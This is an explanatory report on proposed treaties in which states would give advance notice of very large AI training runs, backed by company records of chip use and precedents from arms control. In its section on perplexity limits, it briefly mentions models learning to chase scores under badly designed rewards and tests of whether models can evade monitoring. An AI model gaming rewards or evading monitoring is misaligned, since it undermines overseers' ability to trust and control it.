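# Reciprocal warning regimes for frontier AI compute: who would keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and what they must contain

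## What is a reciprocal warning regime for AI compute?

A reciprocal warning regime for AI compute is a proposed arms-control arrangement in which rival states would tell each other before any very large AI training run begins on their territory. No such treaty exists. The regime would require notice of these runs but would not limit what states build. To make the announcements believable, each state would pass laws requiring its companies to keep records of how they use AI chips, and an international body would check those records.

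The fullest statement of the idea is *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks* by Mark Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada. Part of the idea appeared earlier in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way for inspectors to check what companies do with their AI chips. Among the rules that such checks could support, Shavit listed a duty to report large training runs, "as a confidence-building measure between companies/competitors". That phrase does not mention states, but Shavit intended checks between governments to be one of the design's two main uses.

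### Chips, clusters and operations

In this field, compute means the computing work that AI chips do. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. A training run may produce a new model or improve an existing one. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, which does not change the weights. Both training and inference consist of simple arithmetic steps, called operations, and an AI chip performs many of them at once.

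No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers wire many together into a cluster. Shavit described the large training runs of 2023 as using hundreds or thousands of chips, with fast connections between them, for weeks or months. The research group Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data center passed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in September 2024. The record doubled about every seven months between August 2024 and late 2026.

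The size of a training run is the product of four numbers: how many chips it uses, how many operations each chip can perform per second, what share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and how many seconds the run lasts. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer achieves 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs 4×10^19 useful operations per second and needs about 29 days to reach 10^26. It would need nearly five months to reach 5×10^26, which Epoch AI estimated, as of July 2026, was the size of the largest known training run, Grok 4's. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a treaty threshold that covers only the largest runs when it is written would cover fairly ordinary runs a few years later.

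Runs of this size are hard to hide completely. Daley calls a large one a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it takes chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. In November 2026, the three largest AI data centers could each draw about 820 to 1,040 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the whole city of San Diego averages about 800. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track such sites as they go from empty land to operation, often in under two years. The chips also come mostly from one company, TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists. The board contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which anyone can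 copy and pass on.

Satellites can show a rival that a cluster exists and is busy, but the rival needs information from the people who operate it to learn what it is doing. By Epoch AI's definition, the sites that train models may also run experiments and answer users' requests. A large data center is also not necessarily doing a large training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of late 2025 could complete more than twenty runs in a month on the scale of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. From outside, twenty middling runs look much like one very large one. Shavit similarly notes that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

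Compute is also only a proxy for model capability, which is what governments worry about. Better algorithms can get more capability out of the same number of operations. A model can also gain new abilities without a new training run to declare, if its operator uses more compute on inference so that it reasons for longer before answering. Daley concedes both points but defends training compute as a workable warning indicator for the near term.

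### Daley's reference case

Daley works from a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China agree that each will declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, meaning AI chips of the types and performance that the treaty lists. Nobody in either country may carry out a run above that amount unless it is declared and open to monitoring. Daley puts no figure on the threshold. The rest of the machinery has five parts:

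1. National law obliges AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters, the record keepers, to produce tamper-evident records of chip use. Tamper-evident means that a checker can detect a later change or deletion, though nothing physically prevents one.
2. A technical secretariat under joint government, the verification body, receives narrowly specified records or reports.
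3. The verification body compares them with inventories of chips and with other monitoring.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the body requests managed access: an inspection within negotiated limits, so that the site can shield secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.
5. The two states settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Daley's examples of consequences are closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

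A state can easily give warning of a run by declaring it. The harder problem is verification when neither side has declared a run. Each is then in effect claiming that it has no run above the threshold under way, and its rival has to decide whether to believe that. The records exist mainly to support this claim. Chip inventories are also needed because an operator could hand over flawless records for nine halls of a data center and leave out the tenth, and the records alone would not reveal the omission.

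Daley also calls for filterability, meaning that the proof of compliance should be separable from everything else the records might reveal, and that the inspected side should be able to confirm the separation. The two-country form is a simplification, since other states also host covered chips and cloud services, and a working regime would need their cooperation.

### Why a state might want this, and why it might not

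Without warnings, each government has to guess how far along its rival's AI programme is, and a cautious one will guess high. It may rush its own programme to match a large AI run that its rival never started, or it may learn of a real run too late to respond in an orderly way. Under a reciprocal warning regime, the two governments reduce these risks by telling each other the timing of their large runs, which they would otherwise keep secret.

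Whether the trade is worth making depends on what a lead in AI is worth. According to Daley, warning would plausibly appeal to both sides if both expect development to continue, neither thinks a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and the possible harm from an emergency scramble to catch up outweighs whatever a state could gain by concealment. If a large enough lead instead brings a durable and decisive advantage, the country that is behind might still welcome warnings, but the leader would be giving away part of its advantage and would have little reason to join.

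Daley assumes a shared interest in warning, says openly that the article does not establish one, and does not argue that the favourable conditions hold. Much of the article describes how fear of espionage and doubts about compliance could reinforce each other until no agreement is possible. The reference case is a proposal to help readers think about such a regime, and it would need more work to become a draft treaty.

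### Warning compared with a cap, a pause and a hotline

A cap on compute would forbid training runs above a certain size. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty to do this in a 2023 paper that the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites. A warning regime would instead let a state exceed the threshold as long as it did so openly, which is why Daley calls warning the weaker bargain. It is not obviously easier to verify, since both agreements require someone to be able to detect a secret run above the threshold. But the temptation to cheat is different. A state that breaks a cap gets a model it could not lawfully have had, whereas a state that breaks a warning agreement gets the element of surprise and a model it was free to train anyway.

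Licensing falls between the two. The UN board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before granting access to large amounts of compute. This notification system resembles Daley's scheme, but the board adds that it could grow into licensing for developers. The issuer could then refuse a licence, whereas in the reference case nobody can refuse a properly declared run.

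A pause would stop some or all large training for a time. President Trump ruled out anything like that after meeting President Xi in Washington in September 2026, saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A warning regime does not require slowing training, but it does require disclosure, and in the same remarks Trump said that a country in the lead does not open its work up to others.

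A hotline carries messages once something has gone wrong. It is the only one of these arrangements that the two governments have agreed on. The White House fact sheet from the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" (SI is Trump's preferred abbreviation, for "super intelligence"). In November it was still unclear what would count as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the example of AI agents getting into the other country's sensitive infrastructure, where a quick call might show that no deliberate attack was under way. Such a call could be very valuable, but it would concern a system that had already been built and released, whereas a declaration would be made before the model exists. The channel also doesn't require any company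 to record anything.

### The precedent of missile-launch notices

States have agreed before to warn each other about an activity without limiting it. A test launch of a long-range missile can look like the start of a nuclear attack, so in May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce theirs. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, through risk-reduction centers in the two capitals. The agreement does not limit the number of missiles or tests. It also lets each side withhold much of the detail. The notifying side decides how large an impact area to draw, and for a launch from a submarine it need only name a quarter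 of the ocean as the launch area.

A companion agreement, the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), requires at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

Both have lasted well. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption of the launch agreement since 1988. In 2023 Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, but it says it kept sending notices. The treaty expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices continue, mainly because neither side has accused the other of stopping. More ambitious schemes have fared worse. In 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow, where American and Russian staff would share early-warning data around the clock. Disputes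 over missile defense, funding, liability and tax delayed it for years, and it never opened. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements survive where broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

China has no such agreement with the United States. In July 2026, after China tested a submarine-launched missile in the Pacific, a US official complained that the countries China had warned got two hours' notice at best. China replied that its notice had been sufficient, according to Bloomberg's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). Forty-one states then called for at least 24 hours' notice and argued that notice arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development", Gokce (2026) reported in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*. China rejected their statement. Without an agreed notice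 period, each side could decide for itself whether the notice was adequate.

The 1988 missile launch agreement supports the warning half of Daley's proposal better than the record-keeping half. Early-warning systems detect a missile launch whether or not anyone has sent a notice, so the agreement could work without inspectors, and its six short articles don't provide for them. No comparable system detects an undeclared training run. The companies that own and operate the chips hold most of the evidence of whether one is under way, and they would not be parties to the treaty.

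## Which companies and machines would be covered?

Daley's three record keepers (the laboratory, the cloud provider and the cluster operator) are roles more than kinds of company, and people in each role know different things about the same training run.

### What each record keeper knows

A laboratory's staff know whether its chips are training a new model, improving an old one or answering customers' requests, and they know before a run starts roughly how large it will be. The laboratory is therefore the natural choice to declare runs in advance, though it also has the most to gain from a false declaration.

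A cloud provider that rents out chips knows who each customer is, how many chips they have and for how long, because it has to bill them. Often it does not know what customers do with the chips, since large customers can rent whole machines and run their own software on them. A provider might be able to report that one customer held 30,000 H100s for three months, which is enough for nearly 10^26 operations, but not whether the customer trained anything.

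A cluster operator runs the building, so its engineers know which chips are installed, how they are wired together, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. These measurements give some clue to what the chips are doing, because training one model across thousands of chips requires heavy traffic among them, while small groups of chips can answer users' requests mostly on their own. The operator also controls the access that any monitoring equipment would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches to verification, two of which use devices attached to the chips' network or power supply.

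Suppose a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, which leases the site from the firm that built and runs it. The site operator can confirm which chips are there, and the cloud company can confirm who rented them and when. Only the laboratory knows how efficiently its software ran and how much of the work was training. If it declares 8×10^25 operations, but the chips it rented could have done 3×10^26 in that period, someone has to explain the difference. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses match the developer's description and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The laboratory's records matter most for the first task. For the second, a checker would rely on the other two companies, which can show that chips were in use even if no laboratory has declared anything.

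Many firms hold several roles. Google trains models on chips of its own design in its own data centers, and rents similar chips to other laboratories. The simplest rule is to assign duties by role, so that a firm with three roles keeps three sets of records. But the same management would then control all three sets, and a laboratory inside the firm could hide a run without having to deceive or recruit two other companies. A verification body would therefore need more outside evidence about such a firm, starting with how many chips it has bought.

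Long rental chains have the opposite weakness, since each company can assume that another is keeping the records. National law could make whoever physically controls the chips responsible for the records by default, because a chip is in only one place however many firms have sublet it.

### One threshold for clusters and another for runs

If a treaty only required states to declare runs above 10^26 operations, a company could hide such a run and there would be no records to reveal it. A treaty therefore also needs a cluster threshold, above which operators must keep records all the time, even if they never train a large model. The run threshold then determines which runs they must declare.

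The cluster threshold has to match the number of operations at which a run must be declared. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in AI. If developers achieve 40% of that speed, 8,000 H100s can reach 10^26 operations in a year, and 800 can reach 10^25. If the cluster threshold were above the relevant figure, an operator could complete a run that needed declaring without having to keep any records. In practice the threshold should be well below that figure, because a developer could split one run among several sites.

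Published proposals set very different thresholds. Baker and colleagues would cover only uses of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so that oversight does not intrude on smaller work. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 10^25 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a far lower threshold and would allow clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

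*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of that draft, published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It treats chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the machines holding them can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if a network lets them share a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count, and so would a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Owners could keep smaller stocks of chips outside the monitored facilities, as long as they did not network them into a larger cluster or move them between sites to defeat monitoring.

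Scher and colleagues need such a low figure because their agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24, so the cluster rule protects the ban well. But they would reach 10^22 in 18 days, and nobody would be monitoring them. A warning regime concerned with the largest runs could exempt university departments and small companies.

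Existing laws set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. The Biden order also covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second in one data center, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster that size could complete a reportable run in a month, so an operator with a smaller one could have hosted such a run without reaching the cluster threshold.

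The table shows how much hardware is needed to reach each run threshold, again with chips running at 40% of full speed. For comparison, Epoch AI's growth figures imply that the largest site had more than a million H100-equivalents by late 2026.

| Run size in operations | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Time on a million H100-equivalents | Where the line appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 25 seconds | Monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
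| 10^24 | 290 | 42 minutes | Ban begins in the same draft |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 7 hours | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 3 days | Biden order (revoked), California's SB 53 |

An operator is unlikely to give a whole site of that size to one run. Even so, a cluster threshold of a few thousand chips would cover every site near the record, and almost any of them could cross 10^25 within days or weeks.

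The threshold for training runs is harder to set. At 10^26 operations, a treaty would cover Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at 5×10^26, but miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on December 4 that most of them took less than 10^26, some much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Some strong models would still fall below 10^25. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24.

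Even an informed observer can evidently misjudge whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, which is a good argument for having records. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a commenter called Vladimir_Nesov recalled estimating that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them were probably below 10^26.

Part of the trouble was the unit of measurement, because chips do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Vladimir_Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, whereas older chips were about twice as fast. A month of work on the same chips can therefore yield very different counts depending on the format. The If Anyone Builds It draft settles this by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total in the format used.

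### Is compute still a good proxy?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time for two reasons. As developers spend more on training, it covers more runs that nobody considers remarkable. As their methods improve, they can stay below the threshold while training models that would once have needed a declaration. The second problem matters more for a warning regime, because being surprised by an undeclared model is worse than receiving an unnecessary notice.

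Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence that the second kind of ageing is well under way. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much. backslashN called this bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir_Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations and that newer methods need about a third as much compute, so a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. But if these guesses are right, one more improvement of the same size would put a model as capable as Fable 5.0 well below the line.

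Figures from OpenAI suggest that improvement has sped up, although they are less informative about thresholds than they may seem. They concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the loss of OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

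A compute threshold would catch the improvement if OpenAI achieved it by using more compute, but not if it came from better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once while drawing on compute it had not been using. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Both explanations combine more compute with better methods, and the loss figures alone do not show how much each contributed.

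Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that developers turned to it after progress in scaling up pretraining had slowed, and that it brought dramatic gains in reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

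A treaty can deal with much of this through its definitions. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it is training, and the If Anyone Builds It draft counts it as such. That draft also bans any later round of training above 10^23 operations, a tenth of its general limit. A warning regime would have to add the stages together, or a laboratory could use 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and another 8×10^25 for reinforcement learning without declaring either. It should also count the operations used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which an operator could otherwise label as inference. These definitions would not settle the case of a company that starts from somebody else's published model, because it may not know how much compute went into that model.

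Definitions are no help with the gains from longer inference, which involve no training run at all.

Daley defends compute only as a near-term warning indicator, and expects that what the regime monitors will have to change with the technology. The article appeared in August 2026, and Anthropic's later disclosure makes 10^26 look like a poor choice of threshold for a new treaty. The general argument for using compute as an indicator holds up better, because training at the frontier still takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, or a very large site for a shorter time. A threshold of 10^25 would cover much more of that training.

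A fixed threshold would cover less each year, so the treaty would need a way to revise it. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the head of its secretariat change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. In an agreement between two rivals, either could block a revision that exposed more of its own runs. Lowering the threshold would also mean that each government received more notices and had to work out which of them mattered, and size is a rough guide to that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

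### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead of the hardware. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is pretraining loss expressed on a different scale, and agree on limits that none will cross until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

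Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8 and expects more at around 0.7, though it does not know which. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is a step in the right direction from compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. The remark appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a collection of reactions by the blogger thezvi.

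Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own, but objected to basing a limit on loss because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors stationed at the laboratories.

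A more basic problem for a treaty between rivals is that nobody can measure a model's perplexity until training has begun. A developer can forecast it, but checking it would require access to the model and an agreed set of test data that the laboratory had not trained on. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because models divide text into pieces differently, as thezvi notes. Planned compute is easier to verify because a developer can state it in advance and an inspector can check it against chips and time without opening the model. Including a forecast of the loss in a declaration would help a government judge which notices to worry about, but the forecast could not replace the count of operations as the trigger.

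### Military clusters and chips in third countries

Exempting national-security sites large enough to reach the run threshold would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that wanted to surprise its rival would train its models there, and a commercial laboratory could do the work under a defence contract. Governments would still be tempted to exempt these sites, because monitoring could reveal which ones do national-security work. As Daley points out, the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes.

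A law addressed only to companies would also miss a cluster that a defence ministry runs itself. The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids this by binding each state as well as every entity in its jurisdiction, and by covering all clusters above the size limit, whoever owns them. A warning regime could follow that wording but ask less of military sites. They would perhaps report only the number of chips, their power use and any run above the threshold, without stating the run's purpose. The rival would learn less than it does about commercial sites but would still get the warning. It is doubtful that either military would accept even that.

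Chips abroad raise a problem of jurisdiction, because an American or Chinese laboratory can rent a cluster in a country that has not joined the treaty. Each party could require its own laboratories to declare their runs wherever they take place, and its own cloud companies to keep records at their foreign sites. That works reasonably well when an American laboratory rents from an American provider overseas. If the laboratory rents from a local firm instead, the treaty covers only the laboratory's own records, and nobody independent can confirm them.

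The host country would then have to join, or at least pass a similar record-keeping law. The number of host countries that matter depends on the cluster threshold. At 16 H100-equivalents, nearly every country would have something to monitor, so Scher and colleagues aim for global membership. They propose access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join and sanctions for countries that refuse. At several thousand chips, far fewer countries would matter, and the two governments could begin with those where their own companies already rent.

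## How would a treaty bind private companies?

A treaty binds the states that sign it, but a company owes nothing under it until a national law makes the state's promise a duty for the company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that courts cannot enforce a treaty that is not written to take effect by itself until Congress passes a statute to implement it. Such a statute would matter a great deal to a warning regime because, as Daley notes, states would make the commitment, but laboratories, cloud providers, chip manufacturers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies would carry out much of it, each with its own secrets and incentives.

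A treaty would bind a firm that runs a large cluster in Texas through US law. The treaty would oblige the United States to declare every run above the threshold and to show that it has left none out. Congress would then pass a law that names cluster operators as record keepers and sets the form of their records and how long they must keep them. The law would also set up a national authority, or give the job to an existing department, to write the detailed rules and collect the firm's reports. The authority could enter the site, and it could fine the firm or refer its managers for prosecution if they refused. The law would also have to let the authority pass data to the verification body, because other statutes forbid officials to disclose a company's confidential information.

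Governments have built chains like this before, for chemicals and for nuclear material.

### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, had to regulate chemicals that ordinary companies own and mostly use lawfully. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Article VI lets states make such chemicals for peaceful purposes if they declare the relevant plants and open them to inspection. The convention sorts the chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest rules for those that have few uses outside weapons. A state must declare any plant that handles more than one tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, or makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical.

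Declarations for these two schedules cover planned as well as past activity. Each state reports the coming year's planned production 60 days before the year begins. If a company later plans something extra, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. Advance notice of a training run would be a similar duty.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention binds companies through national law. Each state must forbid everyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state itself, back the ban with criminal penalties, and name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Technical Secretariat sends the inspectors. China issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, before the convention was in force. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing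 act until October 1998. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the first rules for industry on December 30, 1999, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). American chemical companies had no detailed rules for the convention's first 32 months. If the largest AI training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would grow about seventyfold during a delay of that length.

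The 1998 act is codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Anyone who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical subject to the convention, or proposes to do so, must keep records, allow access to them, and submit reports. In those reports, the government may ask only for the minimum information that the international organisation needs to do its work. An executive order, printed beside the act in the Code, makes the State Department the national authority, while the Commerce Department writes the industry rules and obtains the warrants.

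An inspection begins with a request to enter the plant, which the owner can refuse for any reason. The government then needs a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, this is an administrative warrant, and the government doesn't have to suspect the company of anything. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must issue it promptly if officials swear to several points, including that the convention is in force, that the site is one that must report, and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. For a challenge inspection, which another state requests because it suspects a breach, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

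Congress exempted confidential information in company reports from public requests, although the government still passes it to the Technical Secretariat and other member states as the convention requires. Under the U.S. Code, officials and Secretariat staff who knowingly leak it face up to five years in prison. A company that loses secrets to an inspector can sue the United States for compensation. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government must disprove the claim and cannot plead immunity. If a foreign government knowingly helped with the leak, the President must impose sanctions on it for at least five years, unless national security justifies a waiver.

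Much of this would transfer to compute with little change. The two levels of warrant are especially useful, because they allow regular checks without an accusation. Some other provisions would cause trouble:

- Unless the convention requires otherwise, inspections may not extend to research data. At a chemical plant that protects work unrelated to the product that inspectors are checking. At an AI laboratory the log of a training run is arguably research data itself.
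- Plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals get at most one routine inspection a year. A site with a million H100-equivalents could complete more than a hundred runs of 10^26 operations between two visits, so a compute law would have to rely on continuous records.
- The U.S. Code sets a maximum civil penalty of $5,000 for each record-keeping violation, about a sixth of the price of one H100. Refusing an inspection costs up to $25,000 a day, and a knowing violation of either kind can bring a year in prison.

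Export-control law offers a better scale for fines. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the most the statute allowed. A compute law could similarly tie the fine to the cost of the undeclared run.

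### Nuclear accounting

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The agency's standard agreement requires each of these states to run a national system of accounting and control. Plants keep accounting and operating records for at least five years, and the national system uses them to produce reports. IAEA inspectors then check the reports against their own measurements.

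The central calculation is a balance, in which operators add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a physical count. Suppose a site begins the quarter with 20,000 H100s, receives 2,000 and sends 500 away, but a count finds only 21,300. The missing 200 could perform about 2.5×10^24 operations in a year, a quarter of the total for a 10^25-operation training run. The method works well for chips because they can be counted individually. Nuclear material is harder to account for because it sticks to pipes and leaves a measurement error at any large plant.

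National authorities could copy the nuclear system for their chip inventories, but they would need a different kind of record for chip use. Uranium that leaves a store has to be somewhere, whereas computation leaves nothing to weigh afterwards. A chip looks the same whether it spent the quarter on a secret run or answering customers' queries.

Reports would also have to arrive sooner than under the IAEA's standard agreement, which gives a state 30 days after the end of a month to report that month's changes in stock. The agency might not learn until the end of April about something that happened on March 1, and a training run at the largest sites could be over by then.

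The United States and China, the two governments that matter most here, have never accepted the full system of IAEA safeguards. As nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they have only voluntary agreements, under which each offers a list of civilian facilities and the IAEA selects from it. American rules require the operators of selected plants to keep records and report, which is a useful precedent for binding companies. But neither government has ever had to account to inspectors for all its nuclear material, as a compute treaty would require for large clusters.

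### Duties that already exist

No country currently requires companies to keep the records that a warning regime would need. Several have rules that touch part of the problem.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What brings a company under it | Notice before a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Order revoked January 2025; proposal never made final | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 a second | Yes, under the proposal |
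| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since November 19, 2026 | Supplying a large amount of computing power abroad to companies from China and other restricted countries | No |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Sometimes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training a model above 10^26 operations, or starting to | No |
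| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Offering generative AI to the public in China | No |

The closest precedent is a revoked American rule. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to report current and planned training and the location and total computing power of large clusters. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to collect these reports every quarter, including any covered run or cluster purchase that a company planned for the next six months. The reports would have given advance notice of training runs, but only to the company's own government. The duty to report also rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke alone, and it lasted less than fifteen months. A rival government would therefore have little reason to rely on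 a similar order.

The newest American rule grew out of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a licence if they know that the center will provide a large volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 H100s. That is almost the number needed to reach 10^25 operations in a year.

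Parts of the rule could go into a law implementing the treaty almost unchanged. The rule counts data centers together if they are linked to share work. It also covers chips already installed, so an operator needs a licence if it later starts serving a restricted company. Suppliers have to ask who the data center's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the Bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of how the data center checks its customers. If the data center will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The implementing law could treat missing records the same way, so that operators would not benefit from losing them.

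The rule also creates something like a partial chip register. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients are exempt if monthly reports are filed listing the companies involved, the destination, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. These reports are due by the first business day of the following month, much sooner than the nuclear ones. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

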